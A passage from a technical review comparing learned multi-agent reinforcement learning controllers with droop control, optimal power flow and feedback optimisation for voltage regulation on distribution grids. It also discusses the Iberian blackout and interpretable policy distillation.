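- With the bowl, the benefit is 0.06 outside the limit and at most 0.0053 inside it. The inverter absorbs 0.23, which brings the voltage to 1.05, and stops there. This is also the setting that OPF would choose.

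Wang and colleagues designed the bowl because they expected L1 to waste reactive power within the limits and L2 to correct violations too slowly. But the weight α matters as much as the shape of the penalty. If α were 0.07, the inverter on this line would stay idle under all three penalties.

The best penalty depended on the size of the benchmark network. The table gives the median of the seven algorithms' final test results, with the controllable rate in per cent followed by the line loss.

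| Penalty | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90.3 / 0.071 | 77.3 / 1.525 | 40.0 / 0.102 |
| L2 | 75.0 / 0.071 | 67.1 / 1.350 | 51.1 / 0.081 |
| Bowl | 85.4 / 0.077 | 75.0 / 1.450 | 43.2 / 0.098 |

Wang and colleagues recommend the L1 penalty for 33 buses, the bowl for 141 and L2 for 322. They suggest that L2's gentle slope helps many agents adapt to one another. This advice suits the typical algorithm but not always the best one. On 322 buses, MADDPG had a controllable rate of 77.7% with L1 and 67.3% with L2. A utility would therefore have to tune the penalty for each feeder and algorithm.

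Whichever of the three penalties is used, the reward averages it over every bus, so a violation at one bus has little effect. On the 322-bus network with the bowl penalty, raising one bus's voltage from 1.05 to 1.06 per unit lowers the reward by only about 0.00006, even though that one bus makes the whole time step count as a failure.

### Settling for a safe joint action

A small game shows how relative overgeneralisation arises. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the table.

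| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Agent chooses B | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent chooses C | −10 | 5 | 5 |

The best result comes when both agents choose A. Early in training, however, both are exploring, so each faces a partner that acts more or less at random. Against a random partner, A yields an average reward of (10 − 10 − 10)/3, or about −3.3, while B and C each yield (−10 + 5 + 5)/3, or 0. Both agents therefore learn to choose A less often, which makes A even worse for the other. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the average reward is 20p − 10 for A and 5 − 15p for B, so A is better than B only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. When the partner chooses at random among the three actions, p is only about 33%. The agents end up with a reward of 5, and neither can improve on it by switching to A alone,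 because A yields −10 if the partner stays with B.

Without action C, p would start at 50% and the agents would find the better result. Extra safe options therefore make the problem worse. Extra agents also make it worse. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar game for n agents. The reward is n if all of them choose A, zero if only some do, and n/2 if none does. With two agents acting at random, A has the same expected reward as each alternative. With six agents, as on the 33-bus network, the expected reward is 0.02 for A and 0.40 for each alternative.

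A central controller can avoid the problem by comparing the joint actions directly, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains for a game with the same best payoff. But it first needs experience of those joint actions, and their number grows very quickly with the number of agents. In the 2019 study, a network trained to estimate the value of every joint action could not learn the values correctly in the available training time. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simulated hunt. Choosing the best joint action helped the predators catch faster prey on a 5×5 grid, where they had tried most combinations, but slowed them down on an 8×8 grid.

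Even agents that know the best joint actions can fail when there is more than one, because each agent may follow a different one. Suppose either of two inverters could correct a high voltage alone. If both act, the voltage may fall too far, and if each leaves the task to the other, it stays high. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that mixing parts of different best joint actions can be arbitrarily bad.

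Optimistic learning tries to solve the problem while keeping the agents separate. It gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones, because a bad outcome may be due to a partner that is still exploring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version that in effect ranks an action by

(1/β) log E[exp(βQ)],

where Q is the payoff, E is the average over the partner's actions and β sets the degree of optimism. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. In the three-action game with β = 0.2, A is worth 4.7 and B is worth 3.1 against a random partner, so both agents move towards A.

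The evidence from small games is strong. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes two standard ones, each lasting 25 rounds. In the "climbing" game, the best joint action earns 11 points per round, but a mismatch can lose 30. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports a perfect score of 275 for its optimistic method and 150 to 175 for three others. In the "penalty" game, all four methods scored the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty for a mismatch. When the penalty was between 25 and 75, the optimistic method still scored 250, but the other three scored only 50.

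The gain was much smaller in a more realistic task, in which Zhang and colleagues had two agents balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic version scored 169.2, against 167.1 for ordinary independent learning. This difference could be due to chance, given ten runs each and a standard deviation of 4.1 for the ordinary method. The researchers list energy management among the areas where their method still needs testing.

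Optimism could also make a grid more dependent on every device working. If one agent in the three-action game later fails and acts at random, a pair that had settled on A receives −10 two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for a pair that had settled on B.

It is doubtful whether relative overgeneralisation caused the failures in 2021. Wang and colleagues use the term for the effects of having one policy for all seasons and of strong sun being more common in training. Neither involves partners' behaviour, which causes the problem in the game. The voltage reward also lacks this trap in a simplified model where each inverter shifts voltages in proportion to its reactive power, as in the two-bus formula. In that model, the reward with the L2 penalty has a single peak at any given moment, so when no inverter can improve it alone, no joint change can either. The controller on the strange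 winter day was trained with this penalty. Real power flow is not exactly proportional, and each agent observes only its own region, so the trap could still arise.

### Rare conditions in training

Wang and colleagues' tables cast doubt on their suggestion that the agents failed on summer evenings because they had trained too much on strong sun. Without control, low voltages were more common than high ones on every network (23.8% of bus voltages against 8.6% on the 141-bus network, and 15.6% against 2.5% on the 322-bus network). If the test days resemble the training days, the agents had plenty of practice with low voltage.

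The learned controller in the 141-bus case study also cut both problems by about five-sixths. More low voltages remained because there were more to begin with, so these averages are no evidence that the agents neglected the evenings.

Scarce data doesn't obviously explain the winter day either. Training episodes started at random points in three years of data, so about a quarter of them should have been in winter. However, large penalties on sunny days may have influenced the policy more than small ones in winter, even if both seasons were equally common.

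One remedy is to train separate agents for different conditions. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* describes earlier work that did this for household appliances. The researchers grouped similar situations in the training data, trained an agent on each group, and used the agent trained on the most similar situations to handle each new one. Wang and colleagues did not try anything similar, so the effect on their winter case is unknown.

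### Changing partners and shared credit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *PowerNet*, also name the changing behaviour of partners as a weakness of independent learning.

The 2021 results allow a fairly direct test because MADDPG is essentially IDDPG with a central critic. The table shows the controllable rate without and then with that critic.

| Penalty | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
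| L1 | 90.3 → 92.0 | 71.9 → 92.3 | 36.7 → 77.7 |
| L2 | 75.4 → 79.7 | 49.3 → 68.9 | 65.9 → 67.3 |
| Bowl | 87.0 → 89.0 | 74.3 → 91.6 | 40.9 → 67.7 |

The critic helped in all nine cases, usually more on the larger networks. But adding a central critic to IPPO, which turns it into MAPPO, changed the controllable rate by at most about five points and sometimes lowered it. Wang and colleagues suspect that IPPO and MAPPO update their policies too cautiously to follow changes on the network. A central critic therefore works well for one family of algorithms but not for learning agents in general.

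A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents helped. If one inverter out of 38 acts well and the rest act badly, all of them receive the same poor score. COMA addresses this by estimating how much better an agent's action was than its average alternative, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

Qᵢ = Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)].

Here a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions and a′ᵢ is an alternative action by agent i. SQDDPG estimates each agent's contribution differently. These two algorithms led on the smaller networks, but on 322 buses their best controllable rates were 56.6% and 44.0%, far below MADDPG's 77.7%. Their estimates of each agent's contribution seem to become unreliable as the number of agents grows.

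Xu, Zheng and Qu (2023), in *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Decentralized Inverter-based Voltage Control*, argue that a critic that uses data from every agent becomes too hard to train on large networks, so their critics use data only from agents within κ steps on the network. They report successful voltage control with 114 generators, whereas earlier studies had reached about 40. Chen and colleagues similarly give distant agents less weight during training.

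Xu and colleagues also prove that the effect of the omitted agents is at most proportional to γ^(κ+1), where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. If γ were 0.99, as in the 2021 benchmark, increasing the distance κ by one step would tighten this limit by only 1%. The experiment therefore supports the method better than the proof does, unless the influence of distant agents fades much faster than the proof guarantees.

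Another approach builds the value of a joint action from separate values for each agent. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) shows this failing when two agents each decide whether to repair a component in a system that needs only one working component. Agents trained with VDN or QMIX, two standard methods of this kind, repair both components when repairing one would be enough. Two inverters that could each correct the voltage alone present a similar problem. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general theory of how such methods settle on inferior joint actions.

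### One network for unlike devices

In the 2021 experiment, all inverters share one policy network, which also has to work in every season and, on the 322-bus grid, in both rural and urban areas. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing a policy across seasons contributed to the winter behaviour, but they did not train separate networks to test this.

Agents that share one neural network can still control voltage well. Those of Qu and colleagues kept voltages within limits almost all the time on the 33-bus and 141-bus grids. Sharing may still be a problem on the 322-bus grid, where conditions vary more and their results were worse. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* later used the same three grids to measure the effects of training settings such as sharing.

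### Turning the penalty into a constraint

Constrained training is a more direct remedy for voltage violations. The designer sets a permitted level of violations, and training adjusts the weight on violations to meet it. In mathematical terms, the agents maximise

f(π) − λ(g(π) − c),

where f(π) is the expected reward of policy π, g(π) is its expected cost from violations and c is the permitted cost. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the cost is above c and falls when it is below. *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control* (2020) applied this idea to inverters early on. It argues that a badly chosen fixed penalty may fail to keep voltages within limits or lead training to a poor result.

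The method of Qu and colleagues, which has the best recent controllable rates for learned control on the 2021 benchmark, is of this kind. In their own tests, the controllable rate fell on all three networks when the agents used only the immediate cost of an action. When a critic's long-term estimate set the multiplier, the rate was high midway through training but then dropped, because the critic underestimated future violations. According to Qu and colleagues, the 2020 method is similar to this less stable version.

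Constrained training spares the designer from choosing a fixed weight, but the designer must still choose how the cost depends on violations. A cost of 1 for any violation worked on the 33-bus network but failed on the larger ones. When some bus is nearly always outside its limits, this cost hardly changes and gives the agents little to learn from. The best choice overall was a cost of 0.5 when at least 90% of buses were within limits and 1 when fewer were.

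The constraint is also less strict than it sounds. Qu and colleagues scale the cost to run from −1 to 1 and set the permitted level at −0.5. If the scaling is linear and every violation has a cost of 1, a controller could break the limits in a quarter of all time steps and still satisfy the constraint. On the smaller networks, their agents broke them much less often than that.

Constrained training has also helped in other grid tasks. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) trained agents to control electric-vehicle charging. Over 100 test episodes, the method reduced voltage violations by about 45%, energy cost by up to 10.7% and unmet charging demand by up to 35%. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that uses earlier observations, so these figures do not isolate the multiplier's effect.

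### Correcting actions during training

An agent can learn from a penalty that an action was bad, but not what it should have done instead. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) add this information in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*. Their method, HI-LSAC, combines a Lagrange multiplier with corrections like those a human operator would make. A program makes the corrections, and no human takes part in the experiment.

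Before each training step, a simulator calculates the voltages that the agent's action would produce. If any would be outside the limits, the program looks for a better action in the following order:

1. It tries switching a capacitor bank on or off.
2. If that is not enough, it changes a battery's reactive power. To work out the size of the change, it divides the voltage error by the measured effect of one unit of reactive power on that voltage.
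3. If a violation remains, it changes the battery's active power in the same way.
4. If these local changes fail, it tries actions across the whole feeder.

The agent then learns from both the rejected action and the correction. The rejected action always receives a lower reward, and an extra term in training pulls the policy towards the correction. Training also keeps reusing stored corrections, so difficult cases are not lost among the many ordinary ones.

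Akter and Nazaripouya tested the trained controller, without corrections, on a 13-bus feeder. They ran five methods on the same 50 simulated days, each with 24 time steps. PPO is a standard learning algorithm. SAC is another, which encourages exploration, and HI-LSAC is based on it.

| Method | Voltage readings outside limits | Largest deviation (p.u.) | Power loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 0.075 | 0.0110 |
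| SAC | 0.49% | 0.058 | 0.0050 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 0.41% | 0.061 | 0.0054 |
| Rule-based corrections, reactive power only | 0.36% | 0.057 | 0.0056 |
| HI-LSAC | 0 | 0.049 | 0.0044 |

The multiplier alone made little difference. It reduced violations slightly but increased both the largest deviation and the power loss. The corrections seem to have contributed most of the improvement, and HI-LSAC also had the lowest power loss.

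The test has several limits. HI-LSAC is a single central agent that observes the whole feeder, so it does not face the problems of changing partners and shared credit. The comparison includes neither droop control nor OPF. All five methods chose their actions partly at random during the test, as they do in training. A controller in service would normally act without this randomness, and the four other methods might then have caused fewer violations.

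### Averages and rare failures

These results are all averages over test runs, so they can improve while a rare harmful action remains, such as the one on the strange winter day. Because that action broke no limit, a newer controller could score 100% on the benchmark and still push voltages towards the lower limit on winter days.

Akter and Nazaripouya report that, during training, SAC with and without the multiplier achieved higher rewards and smaller average voltage deviations than HI-LSAC but had more violations. An engineer who chose among these controllers by reward or average deviation would therefore have picked a less safe one.

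A short test provides little evidence about rare events, even if the controller gets a perfect score. The percentages in the HI-LSAC table imply 45,600 voltage readings, but readings from the same day are closely related, so the 50 simulated days are a better measure of the evidence. A controller that caused a violation on 6% of days would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 independent days without one. The test therefore cannot rule out a violation every two or three weeks. Showing at the same level of confidence that violations occur on fewer than one day a year would take about 1,100 days without a violation, and those days would have to resemble the ones on which the controller is later used.

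On the largest benchmark network, a controllable rate of 90% still leaves at least one bus outside its voltage limits for an average of 2.4 hours a day. Qu and colleagues report that only a tiny share of bus voltages was outside the limits, so most of these failures were probably small. But training runs on this network vary so much that a utility training its own controller could get one much worse than the typical score suggests.

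Advocates of better training could answer this objection by showing that they had removed the cause of a failure. That would be stronger evidence than a long run of days without failures, because it would give a reason to expect the failure not to return. For the winter case, they could retrain the 2021 controller several times, changing only the penalty in one version and only whether the seasons share a policy in another, then run each version on the same winter day.

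## The case for keeping fixed rules and optimisation

The case for keeping conventional control as the default is that engineers can predict how a device will behave before switching it on. This holds even if learned controllers perform well. Four corner voltages determine how an inverter under droop control will respond to any voltage, including voltages that were never tested. The inverter needs only its own voltmeter, so a broken communication link does not affect it. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the IEEE 1547 standard provides for this arrangement.

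OPF is harder to follow step by step, but anyone can inspect its objective and limits, which are written as equations. An engineer who changes a voltage limit from 1.05 to 1.04 p.u. knows what problem the program will now solve. With a correct model, OPF would also have rejected the strange winter-day settings of the 2021 agents.

Droop control has also been good enough so far. In the 2021 tests, it kept every voltage within limits at least 99.4% of the time. In *From droop to optimality*, Matt, Ortmann and colleagues (2023) simulated a European low-voltage network for a year with minute-by-minute data from 25 households in Texas. With the solar capacity of 2018, no significant overvoltage occurred. When they multiplied the capacity by 2 and by 3.5, in line with forecasts for 2030 and 2035, no method could prevent every violation, and standard droop control allowed the most violations while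 using the most reactive energy.

### Droop control and OPF on a real feeder

*Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods on a small feeder at the Technical University of Denmark. A battery at the far end, standing in for a solar plant, fed in 10 kW through a high-resistance cable, which pushed the voltage there above the 1.05 p.u. limit. A 15 kW load and two solar inverters were connected closer to the substation, and the inverters could supply or absorb reactive power.

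Under droop control, the battery absorbed all the reactive power it could, but its voltage stayed too high. The solar inverters had spare capacity but did not help, because their own voltages were normal. For about two minutes, the voltage at one inverter fell below 0.99, so it injected reactive power and made the overvoltage at the battery worse. Every device followed its curve correctly. The problem came from using only local measurements, so a different curve could reduce it but not remove it in general.

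OPF also failed, even though the researchers knew the cables' properties and measured every load and generator. Its settings left the battery's voltage above the limit for as long as the battery was feeding in power. Small errors in the model were enough to cause this because the program never checked its settings against the resulting voltage. Matt and colleagues got the same result in a later test on a similar feeder. Ortmann and colleagues note that better estimates of the grid's state or a more cautious form of optimisation could reduce the problem, but would make the system more complex.

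The true power-flow equations are also hard to solve, so many OPF programs replace them with a simpler problem that a computer can solve reliably. Dong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control*, point out that the simpler problem gives the exact answer on tree-shaped networks under heavy load but may be far off otherwise. High voltage is most likely on networks with a lot of solar power, and these are often lightly loaded, so the method is least dependable there.

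Another weakness of droop control is that someone has to choose the curve. Suppose the inverter in the midday example from the first section does nothing below 1.04 p.u. and absorbs its maximum of 0.63 at 1.05 and above. It first measures 1.057 and absorbs 0.63, which lowers the voltage to 1.038. That is below 1.04, so the inverter stops absorbing and the voltage returns to 1.057. This cycle never ends if the inverter jumps straight to each new setting. Moving only halfway each time would let the voltage settle at 1.046, but the inverter would then respond more slowly to a passing cloud.

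Murzakhanov, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources*, warn that even the default curves in the IEEE standard may be unstable on some feeders.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, in the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). They found no single cause, but one of the main factors was that Spain's renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed.

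Most of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power at a constant ratio to active power. If a plant produces active power p and absorbs reactive power kp, the simplified formula from the first section gives its effect on the local voltage as about

p(r − kx).

On a distribution line where r is twice x and k = 0.2, this is positive, so the voltage falls when the plant produces less. On a high-voltage line, x may be ten times r. The effect is then −rp, so the voltage rises when the plant produces less.

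According to POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32. They then absorbed less reactive power, and the already rising voltage rose further. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced reactive power absorption and pushed the voltage higher.

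Other conventional arrangements failed too. Spanish rules required conventional generators to match their reactive-power targets at least 75% of the time, but some did not and faced no financial penalty. Operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

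The blackout is strong evidence against leaving reactive power unresponsive to voltage, but not against droop control. By design, a plant under droop control would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, as long as it had capacity left. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive capacity could have prevented the cascade. No learned controller was involved, and in its press statement on the report, ENTSO-E (2026) describes the recommended solutions as technology that operators can already deploy. One of them is to replace fixed power factors with active voltage control (pv magazine, *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout*, 2026).

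The Iberian blackout weakens the argument that a rule is safer because it is in a standard. EPRI (2025), the US Electric Power Research Institute, notes that for many years Spain had required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The grid operator had spotted the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A poor setting written into regulations affects thousands of plants at once and can take years to change.

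Spain has since begun to change its arrangements. Under a service that started on 17 March 2026, plants adjust their reactive power to follow signals from the grid operator (pv magazine, *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control*, 2026). By late October, plants with a total capacity of 15 GW could provide voltage control, out of a potential 32.5 GW (Acosta, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, 2026).

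### Tuning the droop curve

A utility can keep droop control and improve it by calculating a better curve for each inverter. The utility does this offline, and each inverter still needs to measure only its own voltage. Murzakhanov and colleagues choose curves that improve the voltage across the feeder, comply with the IEEE standard and keep the system stable. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* proposes updating the curves every few hours, based on the load expected at each bus.

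Matt and colleagues tested two ways of tuning the curves with neural networks. The first, by Gupta and colleagues, searches for the four corner voltages at each bus that minimise

Σ q² + λ × (size of the voltage violation)²

over past load and solar data. A larger λ gives fewer violations and more use of reactive power. The neural network does its work before operation begins, and the inverter receives an ordinary droop curve. The second method, by Yuan and colleagues, first solves OPF for many past situations. It then trains a small network for each bus to predict the OPF setting from the local voltage alone.

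On a sunny day in the 2035 scenario, the first method had fewer violations than standard droop control but used more reactive power. The second used much less reactive power but had about as many violations as standard droop control. It had learned to be close to the OPF setting on average, which does not guarantee the right setting near a voltage limit, and some of its curves did not reach full absorption even there.

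Both methods were trained on every other day of the year and tested on the whole year, so half the test days were also training days. The curves were retrained for each level of solar capacity. A utility would have less suitable data and would need to retune the curves as its customers installed more panels.

### Feedback optimisation

Tuning cannot make an inverter respond to a problem elsewhere on the feeder. Feedback optimisation does this by combining OPF's objective with live measurements. A central computer repeats four steps:

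1. It collects the voltage v at each inverter.
2. It updates a running total of overvoltage for each one, λ ← max(0, λ + α(v − 1.05)), and a similar total for undervoltage.
3. It multiplies the totals by a sensitivity matrix X, which states how much each inverter's reactive power changes each voltage, to get new settings.
4. It cuts back any setting beyond an inverter's capacity and sends out the results.

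The totals keep growing while a voltage is outside its limits, so the inverters keep increasing their response until the violation ends or they reach capacity. The computer doesn't need data on loads or sunshine because the measured voltages already reflect their effects.

In the midday example, the sensitivity is 0.03. With α = 500 and q = −0.03λ, the voltage goes from 1.057 to 1.054, 1.052 and 1.051, and approaches 1.05 as q approaches −0.23. That is the OPF solution, although the controller never calculated the power flow. If the engineer had entered a sensitivity of 0.06 by mistake, q would still reach −0.23, and faster. With an entry of 0.15, however, the corrections would overshoot and grow.

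With several inverters, a wrong matrix also changes how they share the reactive power. Ortmann and colleagues tested this on the Danish feeder. With a matrix calculated from cable data, feedback optimisation brought the battery's voltage down to the limit by having all three devices absorb reactive power. The team then set every entry in the matrix to 1, as if all the devices were at the same point on the feeder. The voltages still returned to the permitted range, and the objective value was within 12% of the optimum. The true entries were between 0.09 and 0.16, and the team had reduced the gain α from 100 to 10 for this test. The controller therefore needed very little information about the grid, but it still needed a sensible gain.

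The benefit was similar in the later test by Matt and colleagues. Without voltage control, the feeder could carry 8.77 kW from the far end before the voltage reached 1.05 p.u. Droop control raised this to 10.16 kW, and feedback optimisation raised it to 11.23 kW, 10.5% more than droop control. In their simulation, the gain was 10.4%. But the real feeder had only three controllable devices, and the simulation assumed instant, faultless communication.

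Better coordination also cannot make up for a lack of capacity. The table shows the violations that remained over a simulated year. They are measured in per-unit hours, which combine the size of each violation with its duration.

| Solar capacity | Where the new panels are | Droop control | Feedback optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Spread evenly | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 2030 | All at the most isolated bus | 228.4 | 168.8 |
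| 2035 | Spread evenly | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| 2035 | All at the most isolated bus | 524.5 | 409.3 |

Feedback optimisation came close to the theoretical optimum but removed at most about a quarter of the violations that remained under droop control. A learned controller using the same inverters could not have done much better, because removing the rest would require more reactive capacity, less solar output or a stronger line.

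Feedback optimisation may also lag behind rapid changes in load or sunshine because, as Dong and colleagues explain, it has to correct in small steps to remain stable. Their alternative estimates the sensitivities from recent measurements, solves the resulting simplified problem completely, and limits how far the settings can move before the next measurement. *Adaptive Real-Time Grid Operation via Online Feedback Optimization with Sensitivity Estimation* (2021) tests another method that learns the sensitivities during operation, using simulations of a 123-bus feeder. Controllers without neural networks can therefore learn from data too, but these methods learn only the sensitivities and keep the objective and limits explicit.

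Feedback optimisation has already left the laboratory. According to Matt and colleagues, one such controller runs around the clock on a real distribution feeder.

### Learned controllers against stronger baselines

Few studies compare learned controllers with conventional methods as good as these. One is the data-centre study described earlier, in which an optimiser of this feedback type performed best. The year-long simulation by Matt and colleagues also compared feedback optimisation with Yuan and colleagues' curves, which are small learned controllers. Feedback optimisation, with a gain chosen for the task, had fewer violations, but it received every voltage on the network while each learned curve received only one, so the result mostly shows the value of communication.

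*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* also tested five charging hubs at once, and droop control outperformed the learned agent under heavy load. The average voltage was too low for 17 hours without control, 15 with the agent and 2 with droop control. Under mild load, both methods prevented all low-voltage hours. The agent received voltages from across the feeder, whereas each droop controller measured only its own. The agent had also trained on even heavier loads, so this load level was within its training range. The droop controllers used a standard curve that had not been tuned for this feeder.

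The size of that gap depends partly on the measure. Voltage averaged 0.949 p.u. over the day with the agent and 0.998 p.u. with droop control, so it may have been only slightly too low for many of the agent's 15 hours below the 0.95 limit.

Learned controllers did better in a different task, restoring supply to important customers after an outage. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) compares them with two versions of model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem whenever the forecast changes. Each level of forecast error had 504 test scenarios, none used in training. The learned controllers outperformed model predictive control when forecasts of renewable output were less accurate. This is an advantage over a strong conventional method, but it may not carry over to voltage control, where feedback optimisation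 needs no forecast.

Claims of lower power loss still need a test of this kind. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports far lower power loss under two learned controllers than under droop control on a summer day on the 141-bus network. As in the earlier comparison, the droop curve may not have been tuned.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Each learned controller should be compared with a conventional method that has the same information. That means a tuned droop curve for an agent that measures only its own bus, and feedback optimisation for one that receives readings from a region or the whole feeder. OPF can serve as a reference for the best possible result, provided the study makes clear that OPF uses a perfect model.

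Tests should also compare controllers at the same update rate where possible. The agents in the 2021 benchmark chose a setting every three minutes, while feedback optimisation on the Danish feeder updated every ten seconds. A learned controller that could run that fast in practice should do so in the test, and one that could not should be tested at its slower rate, because the delay is part of its performance.

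Equal tuning effort means giving the conventional method the same data and a comparable search for good settings. If researchers try seven algorithms with three penalties and report the best, they should also try many droop curves and feedback gains, and choose among them on separate days from those used for the final test. They should also tune each method for the same balance between voltage and reactive power. Matt and colleagues handle this well by varying λ and plotting violations against reactive power, which shows whether one method is better at every balance or just strikes a different one.

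Finally, all methods should run on the same days with the same inverter limits, delays and measurement errors. *Should we use model-free or model-based control* (2024), a study of battery control, compares data needs, computing time and robustness as well as the usual cost. The test grid should also differ somewhat from the model used for training and tuning. OPF is optimal by definition when the two are identical, but on the Danish feeder a small difference between them made it break the voltage limit.

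## The case for controllers that engineers can read

A controller that no engineer wrote can still be predictable if someone can read what its training produced. Many researchers therefore want operators to be able to inspect a learned controller's decisions before trusting it. Dmitruka and Freivalds argue in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) that engineers need to be able to challenge a switching action, because a wrong one may start a cascade of failures and be hard to justify afterwards.

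Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*. They require that an engineer can see how each input affects the output, and also that an expert can justify the effect to the grid operator and the plant's owner. They say the designer should remove any effect that nobody can justify.

### Scores, copies and readable policies

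The word "explanation" covers methods that give an engineer very different amounts of information. Input scoring leaves the neural network in place and rates how much each reading influenced its output. Distillation trains a simpler, readable model to copy the network. Some researchers skip the network and train a readable policy from the start.

The common scoring methods work as follows:

- Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among the test cases and measures how much the results change.
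- SHAP starts from a reference situation, switches the inputs to their actual values in different orders, and credits each input with its average effect on the output.
- LIME makes small changes to one situation, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them.

SHAP scores do not show how a policy uses an input. Suppose a policy absorbs 0.3 units of reactive power when local voltage and solar output are both high, and none otherwise. To score the inputs when both are high, SHAP switches them from low to high in each possible order and averages the changes. The input switched last accounts for all 0.3, so each input scores 0.15. A policy that absorbs 0.15 for each high input gets the same scores. But when voltage is high and solar output is low, the first policy absorbs nothing and the second absorbs 0.15.

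LIME describes a controller's behaviour only near one operating point. At 1.00 p.u., in the deadband of a droop curve, it would assign voltage no influence, although voltage is the rule's only input. Permutation importance is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as Dmitruka and Freivalds note. Neighbouring voltages on a feeder usually rise and fall together, so the method may rate both as unimportant to a neural network that can use either one.

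A microgrid study shows how open to interpretation the scores are. In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*, Nejati Amiri and Guéniat (2026) trained a single agent to run a simulated village grid in India with solar panels, wind turbines and a battery, and to divide power among essential, business and agricultural loads. LIME attributed one battery-charging decision mainly to surplus renewable power, and one discharging decision to high essential demand and a generation shortage, as an engineer would expect in both cases.

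A less obvious SHAP result was that high business demand made the agent less likely to discharge the battery. Nejati Amiri and Guéniat suggest that the agent was saving energy for more important loads. But in their test with uncertain renewable output, both controllers met all essential demand, while the agent left 36.0 kWh of business demand unserved, compared with 0.8 kWh under model predictive control. The agent may have been saving too much energy. It may also have been protecting the battery, since its reward favours long battery life, and the SHAP scores are consistent with both explanations. They conclude that this kind of transparency supports operator trust, but their experiments are simulations and do not measure trust.

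Training a readable policy from the start avoids the question of whether an explanation matches the controller, because the policy is its own explanation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 studies that train policies as rules, trees, equations or short programs, and 34 that copy an existing policy. The droop curves from the previous section, which Gupta and colleagues tuned with a neural network, also belong to the first group, since the finished controller is a curve with four corner voltages.

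Decision trees are harder to train by trial and error than neural networks. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) reports that training trees directly is unstable and leads to weaker performance. Distillation instead trains a neural network by trial and error, then trains the tree to copy it, which is an easier task.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

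A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which names an action. For example, a tree for an inverter might first test whether the voltage is above 1.05 p.u. and then whether the battery is full.

The obvious way to build a copy is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. However, the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into and the recordings don't cover. VIPER, a widely used method, deals with this by letting the tree generate some of its own training data. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, describe its steps:

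1. Run the current controller in the simulator and record the situations it meets. The first round uses the neural network, called the teacher, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each situation with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled situations to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, favouring situations where a mistake would be costly.
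5. Fit a new tree to the training set and return to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. The weight in step 4 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

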